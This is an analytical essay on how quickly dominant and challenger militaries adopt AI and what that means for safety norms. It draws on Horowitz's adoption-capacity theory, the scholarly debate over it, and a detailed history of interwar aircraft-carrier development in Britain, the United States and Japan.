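# Which Militaries Will Adopt Advanced AI Fastest, and What That Means for Safety Norms

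## What it means for a military to adopt a technology

A military has adopted a technology when it uses the technology routinely and has changed its training, units and plans to suit. Historians and political scientists have long studied how new weapons and methods spread from one armed force to others, through cases such as the battleship, the aircraft carrier and nuclear weapons. They care who moves first because early adoption can shift the balance of power. With artificial intelligence (AI), it also matters because early adopters make early choices about testing, human approval and limits on use. Other militaries may copy those choices or come under pressure to drop their own.

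A common claim is that dominant militaries adopt new technology slowly and challengers adopt it quickly. The best version of this claim attributes the difference to institutions and incentives, without assuming that leaders are foolish. Dominant militaries got there by mastering one way of fighting. Their schools teach that method, their promotion boards reward it, and the officers who decide what to buy made their careers in it. These officers try to use new technology for the job they already do well, and while they are winning, nobody can show them that they are wrong. Challengers have less to protect and cannot win by the established method, so an untried one looks like a better bet.

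Many anecdotes support this. Writing in Military Strategy Magazine in 2023, Wirtz describes how the US Navy's battleship admirals, known as the "gun club", lost their hold on the service as naval aviation grew. In 2016 the general in charge of the US Army's aviation centre explained why he did not want many more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." The gun club is imperfect evidence, though, because the US Navy was one of the two navies that learned to use carriers best, so an entrenched elite slows change but does not always stop it.

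In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010) gave a more careful version of the idea, with a condition that the popular version tends to omit. He argued that rich and powerful states have the advantage when an innovation is merely expensive, but that "smaller and more nimble actors" have it when an innovation requires major changes in doctrine and organization, which the wealthiest states struggle to make. Whether the claim fits AI therefore depends on how much AI requires militaries to change their doctrine and organization.

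Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, applies the claim to the United States today. Drawing on experience as an Army aviation officer, Steckler attributes the country's entrenched habits, slow procedures and weakened industrial base to "decades of sustained military preeminence". But Steckler also expects a total war with an equal opponent to lower most of the barriers, which suggests that the cause is peace rather than dominance. The two explanations are hard to separate because a dominant military has usually not fought for its survival in a long time. Ukraine was never dominant, yet by Steckler's account its top commanders at first resisted the small camera-steered drones that now define the war there, and accepted them when the alternative was losing more ground. Some of the inertia that people blame on dominance is probably common to military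 hierarchies in general.

### Inventing, fielding and reorganizing

Saying that a military "adopts first" can mean that it is the first to invent a technology, to supply its units with working examples, or to reorganize around it. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A dominant military can invent a technology but may not make full use of it. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but valued it mainly as a source of spotter planes for its battleships, while the American and Japanese navies turned it into a mobile airfield (Horowitz 2018, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*). Private companies are the main inventors of AI, which further weakens the link between inventing a technology and adopting it. In the ChinaTalk interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz worried that American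 firms would make the breakthroughs while the American government lagged in using them, and that China might arrive later but "adopt the upside faster".

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, put rough numbers on the same point on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025. If the best American labs are six to twelve months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but the US military is five or perhaps ten years behind the frontier in adoption, a one-year lead in invention matters very little. The adoption figures are offhand estimates that lump every kind of AI together, but the argument holds even if they are well off. Scharre calls the result an "adoption competition" and rejects the term "arms race", which scholars reserve for abnormal military spending driven by rivalry.

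Access to new technology has rarely decided which militaries won. In *Cavalry to Computer*, a 1994 essay in The National Interest, Andrew Krepinevich counted as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century and found that all the major militaries of the day got access to the new technology fairly quickly. Most of them failed to build new organizations and new ways of operating. Horowitz's 2018 article gives the example of mid-nineteenth-century Europe, where every country had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but the Prussian army was the one that worked out how to combine them to move and concentrate its forces rapidly. In 1940 the British and French had roughly as many tanks as the Germans on the Western Front, of similar quality, as well as modern aircraft and radios, but the Germans had spent the years between the wars working out how to use these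 things together.

Krepinevich's list of military revolutions is biased toward cases where reorganization mattered, because he defines a military revolution as new technology and systems combined with new operations and organization. The list would leave out a device that every army added to its existing units without harm. Still, his account narrows the claim to the version most worth testing, that a dominant military may invent and field a technology early but reorganize late.

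### Four steps, from access to a redesigned force

A military has much to do between acquiring a technology and reorganizing around it. *Emerging Technology + International Security*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Erik Lin-Greenberg, gives the standard sequence from Everett Rogers, who studied how farming innovations spread: people learn of an innovation, form a view of it, decide whether to adopt it, implement it and confirm their decision. For armed forces, most of the difficulty is in implementation, so it helps to divide that stage into steps.

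1. **Access.** Personnel can open the software or draw the equipment. The evidence is contracts, approvals and accounts.
2. **Routine use.** They use it in ordinary work, without a special project or a visiting engineer to keep it going.
3. **Changed workflows.** A unit does a job in a different order, or with different people, because the tool exists.
4. **Redesigned forces.** The military changes its units, training, careers, purchases and war plans around what the tool makes possible.

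Full adoption requires the fourth step. A military can be far along on the earlier steps and have barely started the fourth, as American targeting shows. Maven, a US system that has used AI to pick out objects in imagery since 2017, raised the number of targets that staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, according to an official whom Steckler cites. The figure reached 5,000 after Maven's operators gained access to Claude, Anthropic's language model. The United States may well rank first in the world in routine use of AI for targeting, and the workflow has clearly changed. Yet Steckler judges that this speed neither brought strategic success in the 2026 air campaign against Iran nor changed how America fights. According to the Pentagon's own strategy, becoming an "AI-first" force "requires more than integrating AI into existing workflows".

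The fourth step, a new way of fighting, is also easy to fake, because a military can reorganize its units without changing how they fight. In 2006 the US Army tried flying drones alongside Apache attack helicopters in Iraq, and a commander there reported that mission success rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. In 2014 the Army made a version of this a standing arrangement, with Apaches and Shadow drones under one command, and kept it until 2025. But according to Steckler, a critic who served in one of these squadrons, helicopter crews used the drones as extra eyes and went on fighting as before, and some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. This is one officer's interpretation, but the end of the programme supports it.

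Outsiders will often struggle to tell which step a military has reached. A human pilot flies the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, from a remote station. Horowitz's 2018 article points out that a version flown by an algorithm would look identical from the outside, because only the software would differ. Militaries also choose measures that flatter them. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College's press, criticises American procurement for favouring accuracy and reliability over the cost of each effect on the enemy and the time needed to field a revised version. A force that leads on its preferred measures could still be far behind on others.

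### Many adoptions under one name

AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile, so militaries do not adopt it all at once. There are at least five kinds of military AI, each with its own costs, obstacles and likely leaders.

Office software is the least disruptive technology to adopt. The Pentagon's in-house platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 2 million users in a single week in September 2026, which shows wide access and at least occasional use (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About half a million are "power users", a loose category but one closer to routine use (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A task force has begun to streamline workflows for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps (Collins 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating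 Pentagon's AI Transformation*). The numbers thus fall quickly from occasional use to routine use to changed workflows. The first step was easy because nobody has to give up a ship or a squadron to make room for a chatbot.

Decision-support systems sort data, or propose targets and plans, for people to act on. One example is Maven, which Horowitz in 2018 classed as a sustaining innovation, meaning one that helps an organization do its existing task better. Maven speeds up the analysis of drone video, which does not change the standing of fighter pilots. Software that helps run a whole battle would be a disruptive innovation, as scholars use the term, because it would need new specialists and new routes to promotion and could shift status away from the people who now hold it. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, said on ChinaTalk that transformative effects are most likely to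 be found in this kind of battle coordination. A military might therefore find decision support easy to adopt for analysis but very hard to adopt for running a battle.

Drone guidance has moved fastest in Ukraine. A pilot picks the target, and software flies the last stretch after jamming cuts the radio link. Joshi heard that ordinary pilots hit their targets perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time, and that pilots using guided drones hit 80 percent or more after about half an hour's training. Steckler cites similar figures from a 2025 think-tank study and a price of $300 per guidance module, but adds that the strikes remain imprecise and every drone still needs at least one human pilot. At that price, the main obstacle is producing drones by the hundred thousand rather than paying for them, and even a country that leads the world in AI research may be unable to produce that many.

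Autonomous weapons select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Warships have carried them since at least the 1980s, in the form of air defences with an automatic mode for missiles that arrive too fast for a person to respond. The US Navy accepted these systems, which protected existing ships and careers. But the US military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, and so competed with those ships and careers. Horowitz attributes the refusal to bureaucratic resistance.

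Cyber tools for attacking or defending networks need no factories or supply lines. According to the summary of the same interview that Luisa Rodriguez posted, Scharre expects AI adoption to be fastest in cyber operations. He also thinks appetite for risk may determine who gains, because an attacker can release a program whose behaviour nobody can quite predict, while a defender will hesitate to run one on its own network.

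The same country will not necessarily lead in all five, and calling a military "ahead in AI" means little without specifying the kind of AI and the step on the scale.

### Practices, norms and the pressure to race

A military that adopts a technology may or may not adopt safety practices with it. A safety practice is anything a military does to prevent a system's failure or misuse, such as testing, review, limits on use or human approval. The Pentagon cleared ChatGPT for unclassified work only after months of security testing, as Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. In nuclear early warning, American operators want two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar, to confirm a missile launch. A military can follow a practice like that even if no other military does, and can do so in secret.

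A safety norm is a practice that militaries expect of one another. One sign of a norm is that a military without the practice has to explain itself. Legal review of new weapons is partway to becoming a norm. The United States and many other Western militaries check each new weapon against the law of war, but other countries do not, and the United States has tried to persuade them to start. Laws differ from norms because they bind states whether or not anyone expects them to comply, and many norms are not backed by law. The law of war covers AI weapons as it covers any others, but when Scharre spoke to 80,000 Hours, there were no global rules specifically for military autonomy. A widespread belief may be neither a norm nor a law. Scharre notes that senior American officers talk as if a human must always be "in the loop", though official US policy does not require it.

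That last case matters because competition puts beliefs of this sort under pressure. Race pressure is the incentive to field a system sooner, or with less checking, because a rival may get ahead. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided badly but faster. Scharre worries that China's military might accept more failures because it feels behind. According to Graham, the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls to slow AI development in September 2026 by rejecting "unilateral disarmament". If challengers do reorganize faster, does that increase the pressure, or would two militaries adopting at the same pace push each other just as hard?

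The order of adoption may also determine whose safety practices spread. Early adopters will have the first manuals, the first accidents to learn from and the first systems to sell. A military that buys a drone from them might also adopt their testing rules, or it might not. The strongest military has other ways to persuade, as its work on weapons reviews shows, so its practices might spread abroad even if it was slow to adopt the technology.

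## How cost and organizational change set the speed of adoption

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz expected states to copy successful weapons and methods quickly. No world government protects states from their rivals, so a state that keeps fighting in an outdated way risks defeat, which should push it to imitate whoever is winning. If Waltz were right about the speed, dominant militaries and challengers alike would adopt a new weapon soon after seeing it work.

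States often fail to adopt major military innovations. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare without success, according to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. As Horowitz noted in 2010, most countries prefer to buy submarines and anti-ship missiles that threaten carriers, and many states that could build nuclear weapons have accepted American protection instead. Theo Farrell, who studied the Irish Army after independence, found that armed forces also often imitate the outward form of stronger ones, even against their own interest. For that reason, an air force might keep buying a few advanced crewed jets when swarms of cheap drones would suit it better.

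Waltz's argument addresses why a state would want to adopt an innovation, but not whether the state can pay for it or whether its military can reorganize to use it. Horowitz built a theory around those two constraints.

### Money and organizational capital

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory covers major military innovations, meaning large changes in how leading militaries fight. Each has a "demonstration point", when a first mover's actions show other states roughly what the innovation can do. For nuclear weapons, this was the bombing of Hiroshima. Other states then have to respond, and according to the theory, their responses depend largely on how much money and organizational change the innovation requires.

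Financial intensity refers to the resources a state must mobilize to adopt a military technology. It depends mainly on the cost of each unit, and it is lower when the technology also has civilian uses, because companies pay for much of the development and spread the results in search of profit. Armies used railways to move troops in the nineteenth century, but commercial demand for fast shipping led many countries to build dense rail networks, so no army could keep a lead for long. Stealth aircraft have no civilian market, and other countries have found them unusually hard to copy.

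Organizational capital is a military's capacity to change its doctrine, education and training. It can't be observed directly, so Horowitz estimates it from research spending, the organization's age and the breadth of its "critical task", the job it believes it exists to do. A military that spends more of its budget on experiments should find it easier to adopt something new, and a broad critical task leaves room for new methods. Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) gives the US Army in Vietnam as an example of a narrow one. The Army had come to see its job as applying overwhelming firepower, measured success by counting enemy bodies, and struggled to adopt counterinsurgency methods.

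Age slows adoption because a military accumulates layers of approval and people with a stake in existing methods. Horowitz measures a national military's age from the last change of regime or the last major war the country lost, rather than from its founding, presumably because such shocks break up old habits. By this measure, a dominant military will usually count as old.

A state successfully adopts an innovation when it has at least the money and organizational capital the innovation requires. A state that falls short can look for a countermeasure, ally with a state that has the innovation, or stay neutral. Treating each requirement as high or low gives four combinations.

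| Cost | Organizational change | Who should adopt first | How long a lead should last | Horowitz's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The few states that are both rich and flexible | Long, because most others drop out or look for a counter | Aircraft carriers |
| High | Low | Rich states, including the dominant one | Until the cost falls | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | New or flexible organizations, rich or poor | Long over rigid rivals | Suicide attacks |
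| Low | Low | Anyone who wants it | Short | None |

Horowitz uses these combinations to argue that dominant militaries struggle more with reorganization than with cost. His book has no case of an innovation that was both cheap and easy to adopt. Office chatbots may be the closest that military AI comes to that combination.

Nuclear weapons are enormously expensive, but even a crude one changes the balance of power, and using it takes comparatively little military skill. A state can also spread the expense over many years. The United States, the world's richest country, built them first, and the cost has since fallen as knowledge and experienced scientists have spread. The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* of Horowitz's work points to North Korea as a difficulty for his theory, since it built nuclear weapons with one of the world's poorest economies. Military budgets range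 from about 1 to 10 percent of national income, and a frightened government can greatly increase its share. Horowitz claims only that capacity is necessary, so predicting adoption also requires explaining which states want the technology.

Suicide attacks have the reverse requirements, little money but substantial organizational change. Horowitz cites an estimate of $150 for the materials, so cost should not keep any group from adopting them. But a group had to change whom it recruited and how it trained them, and accept the loss of its own members. Leaders of older groups also owed their standing to other methods. The Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA all failed to adopt the tactic for many years after it appeared in Lebanon in the early 1980s. Al-Qaeda had money, committed members and no operating habits of its own to defend. Even so, before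 the embassy bombings of 1998 it sent commanders to learn from Hezbollah, despite a serious religious divide, because much of what they needed was practical knowledge that money could not buy.

### Why disruption is hardest for leaders

Horowitz drew on research about businesses. Rebecca Henderson studied the semiconductor industry and Clayton Christensen studied disk drives. Both found that established firms handled sustaining innovations well and disruptive ones badly. The firms' expertise made them slow to see the promise of a new approach and gave many of their employees reasons to oppose it.

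In a military, the people with the most to lose from change also choose the next generation of leaders. Stephen Rosen found that new methods take hold when officers who specialize in them can win promotion, but a promotion board of fighter pilots or ship captains may not see experts in algorithms as future commanders. Concern about status also slows adoption. An air force that relies on drones has less reason to put fighter pilots in charge, and as of 2018 the US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, had been hesitant to invest in drones.

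Success makes these problems worse. Horowitz warned that leading militaries can believe they are ahead until their lack of imagination harms them.

Project Maven threatened nobody's career, but the X-47B could have led to a stealthy armed drone that took over naval aviators' missions. The Navy instead spent the available money on the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed jets such as the F-35.

The MQ-25 makes Horowitz's explanation more convincing, because it shows that the Navy did not object to drones on carriers. The Navy bought a drone tanker that would help its pilots instead of a strike drone that might have replaced them. But a stealthy strike aircraft is also likely to cost more than a tanker and to be harder to develop successfully, so a navy with no pilots' jobs to protect might have made the same choice.

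Broader evidence has the same weakness of fitting more than one explanation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes AI's growing role in decision support and intelligence analysis, and warns that wider adoption could prove harder, especially in physical autonomous systems. We would expect this pattern if Horowitz's theory is right, but also simply because machines that have to move, survive and shoot are harder to build than software.

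### Can anyone measure organizational capital?

The sharpest criticism of the theory concerns its statistical test. Gilli and Gilli re-examined Horowitz's analysis of suicide attacks in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that the case no longer supported the theory once they corrected the analysis's design. Horowitz replied in January 2015 on H-Diplo, an online forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, and Gilli and Gilli answered him there in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*.

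The data cover 233 terrorist groups, of which 41 adopted suicide attacks. Horowitz used a group's age as a proxy for its organizational capital, and calculated age by subtracting the founding year from 2006. A group that formed in 1983 and broke up a year later therefore had an age of 23, although it never had time to become bureaucratic. Age calculated this way really measures how recently a group formed, and 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those groups may have been more flexible, as Horowitz believes, but people who already wanted to carry out suicide attacks may also have formed new groups to do so.

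Horowitz answered that founding date is the right measure because the theory's core prediction is that groups founded before the tactic's debut, around 1981, should adopt it less often than later ones. He also ran new tests with a different measure of age, including one that excluded groups that had disappeared before 1987. The new tests address the complaint about defunct groups, but they do not show why the later groups formed, so Gilli and Gilli seem to have the stronger argument here.

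The critics also tried replacing age with size, because Christensen's work is about the troubles of large firms. Larger groups were no less likely to adopt, and in some tests they were more likely. Horowitz objected that size is irrelevant to his theory and that the critics' size bands were too wide, with one running from 100 to 1,000 members. His objection to the bands is reasonable, but his claim that size is irrelevant is weaker, because a footnote in his own 2010 article had suggested that size might make disruptive innovations harder to adopt.

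Horowitz also assumed that every group had an interest in suicide attacks, so his analysis treats a group that did not want to use them as one that could not. The same problem applies to national militaries. Gilli and Gilli added a rough measure of motive, the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army, reasoning that groups facing stronger armies have more need of unusual methods. Horowitz's key variable then lost statistical significance in seven of nine tests. He pointed out that most suicide attacks hit fixed targets, and that a count of armoured vehicles is a poor measure of how well a police station is defended. This is a fair criticism of their explanation, but it does not show that his is correct. Both sides think organization matters, and Gilli and Gilli argue elsewhere that organizational obstacles slow the spread of drone warfare.

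Explaining adoption by flexibility is also circular if analysts judge a military flexible because it adopted something. Horowitz saw this problem and called for measuring flexibility just before the innovation appears. The reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies doubts that he avoided it, because he never properly defines organizational capital, and adds that old organizations may have survived because they adapt well. Horowitz also infers what an innovation requires from the first mover, which is open to a similar objection. Hezbollah's youth when it began its attacks then counts as evidence that the tactic suits young groups.

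For AI, researchers could avoid much of this by recording now how often officers with AI expertise are promoted, how much each military spends on experiments and how broadly it defines its mission. They could then publish a ranking of militaries before anyone knows which reorganized first, so that the ranking could be tested and possibly proved wrong.

### Two futures for military AI

In 2018 *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* used the theory to sketch two ways AI might spread, without committing to either. In the first, militaries would build on commercial AI. Companies would sell it across borders, researchers would publish their methods, and rivals would soon copy each advance. Firms in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore could become leaders or fast followers. Because their software would be of similar quality, militaries would compete on how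 many machines they could field and how well they organized themselves to use them.

In the other future, countries that took the lead in military AI would keep it. Training the best algorithms might take more computing power than most countries can afford, or the most valuable uses might come out of military research with no civilian counterpart. Horowitz's main example of such a use was software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Even image recognition, which has obvious civilian uses, might need extra protection against hacking and deception. Competition would then stay among powers such as the United States, China and Russia, and the leading one would be the most likely to fail to reorganize.

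The commercial assumption has held. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes American plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on classified and unclassified military networks. Copying has also been quick. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Its *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps speed up imitation. An article in War on the Rocks argues that because of distillation, export controls are no longer enough to preserve a strategic lead.

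Computing has nevertheless stayed expensive and concentrated, as in the scenario where leads last. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much of it as Nvidia in 2026. World capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026), so a country has to keep buying to hold its share. Horowitz expected that if most countries could not afford the hardware, AI would spread through trade, agreements between governments or espionage. Smuggling is another route, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled through 2025 make up roughly a third of China's computing power.

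Horowitz also assumed that an algorithm would need far less computing power after training. That is true of the small programs that steer a drone to its target, but a language model that thousands of staff use all day still needs a lot of computing power. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point stresses that AI in operations needs continuous computing at scale. A military can download a strong model and still lack the machines to run it for everyone who needs it.

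Horowitz wrote about narrow AI systems, each built for one constrained task, and expected these to matter most to militaries for the next two decades. Of his assumptions, this one has held up worst, since within eight years the Pentagon was giving its staff general-purpose language models.

The outcome so far mixes the two futures. Almost any military can get a model months behind the best, while the United States has most of the machines for running models at scale. Neither fact guarantees that a military will reorganize, and *Constraint Breeds Lethality* argues that America's gap in military AI is institutional, not technological. Military-only research could still produce a lasting lead in battle coordination, where the commercial model is only one component. The rest of the system depends on classified data, links to weapons and sensors, and protection against an enemy trying to fool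 it, none of which a rival can download.

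## Aircraft carriers: how the navy that invented them fell behind

Aircraft carriers, Horowitz's example of an innovation requiring both high cost and major organizational change, also appear often in arguments that dominant militaries adopt slowly. In the RAND study *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations*, Hundley (1999) concluded that dominant forces rarely bring about revolutions in warfare, and gave the British navy's failure to develop carrier warfare as an example. Hundley acknowledged in a footnote to that passage that the US Navy, one of the world's two dominant navies at the end of the First World War, did develop it.

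### How Britain lost its lead

Britain was well ahead in 1918. HMS Argus, which entered service that year, was the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, and British aircraft had already attacked targets on land from the sea. The United States had no carrier until 1922, when it finished converting a coal ship into the USS Langley. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation*, the Langley resembled the Argus and offered no major technical improvement on British designs.

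Also in 1918, the British government put all its military aviation under a new service, the Royal Air Force (RAF). The navy kept its carriers but lost control of the aircraft and most of the officers who knew how to use them. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (Van Tol 1997), a comparison of the British and American navies, reports that the naval aviators who had begun experimenting with air strikes from ships moved to the RAF as a group. Promotion there depended on believing in strategic bombing, the use of long-range bombers to win a war directly. Ambitious officers who stayed in the navy had better routes to promotion than aviation.

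The officers who stayed had learned in the war to value aircraft for finding the enemy fleet and for spotting, which meant watching where the battleships' shells fell and correcting the aim. Gunners needed spotting because their long-range guns could reach ships they could not see. Van Tol argues that the idea was so clear that it left little room for questions. The navy also had few ways of asking them. Its staff colleges had low standing, and admirals tended to assume that they had reached their rank because they knew the answers.

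Britain had built its first carriers before anyone understood what sustained flying from a ship required, and it could not afford to replace them. These ships limited which aircraft the navy could use, and the aircraft determined its tactics, so the navy was "learning the wrong lessons from the wrong ships". The RAF opposed enlarging the carriers' aircraft capacity because the navy would then want more aircraft, and the RAF preferred to buy bombers.

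The shortage of aircraft also affected later ships. Naval Gazing's *Carrier Design and Organizational Structure* (2024), a blog post based on Norman Friedman's history of British carriers, suggests that the navy armoured its new carriers' hangars partly to protect the few aircraft it had. The armour was so heavy that the ships could carry even fewer aircraft.

### War games, a bureau and the Langley

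The US Navy did much of its early thinking about carriers through war games, before it had any carriers. Officers at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, fought imaginary battles under rules that the staff revised as data came in on real aircraft. By the early 1920s, these games had suggested that a carrier delivers its striking power in pulses, unlike a battleship, which can keep firing. They also suggested that the number of aircraft in the air matters a great deal, that the side that strikes first has a large advantage, and that the best first target is the enemy's carrier. By 1923, the results were influencing fleet exercises and ship design.

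Congress and the navy also gave aviators their own organization, the Bureau of Aeronautics, in 1921. It controlled its own money and could spend it on unglamorous things such as engine starters and the gear that stops a landing aircraft. Its first chief, Rear Admiral William Moffett, held the post until his death in 1933, long enough to win allies in Congress and protect officers with unusual ideas. A law that van Tol dates to 1925 then required the commanders of carriers and naval air stations to be aviators. Pilots usually flew for only a few years, and the law gave them commands to aim for afterwards, which provided the route to promotion that Rosen considered essential.

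Captain Joseph Reeves took command of the battle fleet's aircraft squadrons in October 1925. He was an expert on battleship gunnery who had just run the tactics department at Newport, where he had learned to judge a carrier by how many aircraft it could put in the air. The Langley had never put up more than six at once (Wildenberg, *Midway*, 2005).

The main obstacle was landing. Langley's crew had copied the British procedure of lowering each aircraft into the hangar on a lift before the next one could land. This took about five minutes per aircraft in the mid-1920s, according to Naval Gazing. Under Reeves, the crew instead pushed each aircraft to the front of the deck and left it there, behind a barrier that would stop any later aircraft that missed the wires. The next aircraft could land about 30 seconds later.

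Naval Gazing shows how much this mattered with a simple calculation. Suppose aircraft return with 20 minutes of fuel left. If the first lands at once and the others follow at five-minute intervals, the carrier can recover five before the rest run out. At 30-second intervals, it can recover 41. A bigger hangar would not have solved this problem. The "deck park", as sailors called it, allowed a carrier to use more aircraft both by adding parking space and by getting them down in time.

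Before Reeves, Langley had carried about a dozen aircraft. By February 1926 it could keep 16 in the air, and a year later 22. In April 1928 it sailed for Hawaii with 42 on board, 36 of them on the flight deck. The pilots had objected to keeping aircraft on the deck, because a pilot who missed the wires could take off again if the deck was clear. Reeves overruled them. A British captain would have found that difficult, since he usually had no aviation training and his pilots could complain to the RAF.

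The number of aircraft mattered because carriers could hit hard but were easy to disable. Before radar, a carrier could almost never detect an incoming strike in time to stop it, so its best protection was to wreck the enemy's flight deck first. In American exercises in the early 1930s, the carrier that struck first won repeatedly. A larger air group could search for the enemy and still have enough bombers left to attack.

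The Battle of Midway in June 1942 tested this reasoning. American carriers usually carried 72 aircraft each and Japanese carriers 63, so the three American carriers had almost as many aircraft as the four Japanese. The deck park made room for an extra squadron of scout bombers on each American ship, and one of these squadrons helped set three Japanese carriers on fire within minutes. Wildenberg believes the battle would have gone very differently without it. Luck also played a large part. The American squadrons attacked without proper coordination, and the dive-bombers from two carriers happened to arrive together, while those from the third never found the enemy.

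### Japan's route to the same weapon

Japan started with British help and apparently copied at least one British mistake. British designers had given some carriers a second, shorter flight deck at the front to speed up launches. Japan's first large carriers, the Akagi and Kaga, also had multiple decks, and Wildenberg infers from the timing that the idea came from British advisers, though no document proves it. The arrangement worked so badly that Japan had to rebuild both ships in the mid-1930s. The US Navy may have avoided the mistake because it had stopped exchanging information with Britain by 1922.

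*Japan's "Carrier Revolution" in the Interwar Period* (Tsukamoto, 2016) traces Japan's interest in carriers to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The treaty limited Japan to ten battleships, too few for the decisive battle it planned against the American fleet, so its navy tried to make up the difference with carriers, submarines, cruisers and land-based bombers. Since the treaty prompted all of these efforts, it doesn't explain why Japan did best with carriers. Tsukamoto attributes that success to a separate Naval Aviation Department, a career path for aviators and a culture of hard training and experiment.

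Japan did this with an economy about a fifth the size of America's. In April 1941 it grouped its carriers into a single air fleet, and in December it sent about 350 aircraft from six of them against Pearl Harbor. It was less successful at sustaining the force. The navy trained too few pilots to replace its losses, and its promotion rules kept aviators from gaining much influence at the top.

### Was dominance the cause?

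Britain's naval dominance does not explain why it fell behind the United States. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, Congress had approved the largest naval expansion in American history during the First World War. The Washington treaty then allowed the two navies equal tonnage in battleships and carriers, and both had many admirals who believed in battleships. By developing carriers, the US Navy helped make its own main skill obsolete, which a dominant military will not do according to the popular claim.

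Japan is a better example of a challenger, since the treaty allowed it only three-fifths as much tonnage. But it was still the world's third naval power, and its navy was also attached to battleships. Even at Midway, six months after Pearl Harbor, Admiral Yamamoto kept his most powerful battleships far behind the carriers, waiting for a decisive battle between surface fleets.

The best explanation for Britain's trouble is the bureaucratic split between its navy and its air force. The split accounts for the lack of senior champions, the poor aircraft and the shortage of experiments, and neither the United States nor Japan had a separate air force. The United States came close to creating one, but General Billy Mitchell's campaign for air power and against battleships instead pushed naval aviators to prove what they could do at sea.

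Money also mattered, though Hone and Mandeles (1987), in *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies*, note that all three navies faced spending cuts after 1919. Britain had already spent its money on carriers. This problem came from building first, and a small navy that built early would have had it too. The United States nearly made a similar error in 1927, when an official board recommended buying five small carriers of a design that turned out to be unsatisfactory. Van Tol doubts that the Royal Navy could have overcome the limits of its ships and aircraft, even if it had kept its aviators and seen the potential of carrier strikes.

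The treaty limited all three countries, but it happened to help Britain's rivals. It stopped the United States and Japan from finishing their new battle cruisers (fast, heavily armed warships) and let each convert two of them into carriers far larger than any then in service. The US Navy learned the most on its two, the Lexington and Saratoga, which it would have completed as battle cruisers without the treaty.

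Dominance may still have contributed to Britain's overconfidence. Van Tol says that the Royal Navy, as the early leader in carriers, sometimes assumed that its way of operating them was the right one. But that confidence came from being first with carriers as well as from having a powerful fleet, and the British case alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Van Tol and Naval Gazing also don't independently confirm each other's accounts of the RAF, because Van Tol's article is based on a 1994 study by Thomas Hone, Norman Friedman and Mark Mandeles, and Naval Gazing relies on Friedman too.

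The American record supports the popular claim more strongly if the measure is reorganization rather than early use. Van Tol dates the mature American concept to 1944, when carriers acted as an independent force against targets at sea and on land. That was 22 years after the Langley entered service and more than two years after the United States entered World War II.

In *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, Jones (2026) describes how the US Navy saw the potential of carriers but did not reorganize around them. In a 1929 exercise the Saratoga launched 83 aircraft in a mock raid on the Panama Canal, and in 1932 the Lexington carried out a mock attack on Pearl Harbor. Official reports on both focused on operational shortcomings and included little about what the raids meant for strategy. As late as 1939, Admiral Ernest King, one of the navy's more forward-looking officers, warned against using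 carriers for sustained strikes.

The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor then crippled the Pacific Fleet's battleships and left carriers as the main offensive weapon by default. The navy was not ready to use them together. Around Guadalcanal in late 1942, its carriers fought singly or in loose pairs, without standard formations or reliable control of their fighters, and the navy lost the Wasp and the Hornet. The captain of the Enterprise wrote that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine". In mid-1943 the navy adopted a common doctrine that let commanders move carriers between groups without retraining. By early 1944, Task Force 58 was operating many carriers as one force.

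Some of the delay was reasonable. In the 1920s, naval aircraft could not carry a bomb that would sink a battleship, and torpedo attacks against a well-armed ship were close to suicidal. The United States also had too few carriers to practise using several together. But war games did not need real ships, and van Tol finds it puzzling that there is no record of Newport gaming such operations in the 1930s, even after Reeves had become commander of the whole US fleet. Attachment to battleships probably did slow the US Navy's last step, although it had handled the earlier steps better than any other navy.

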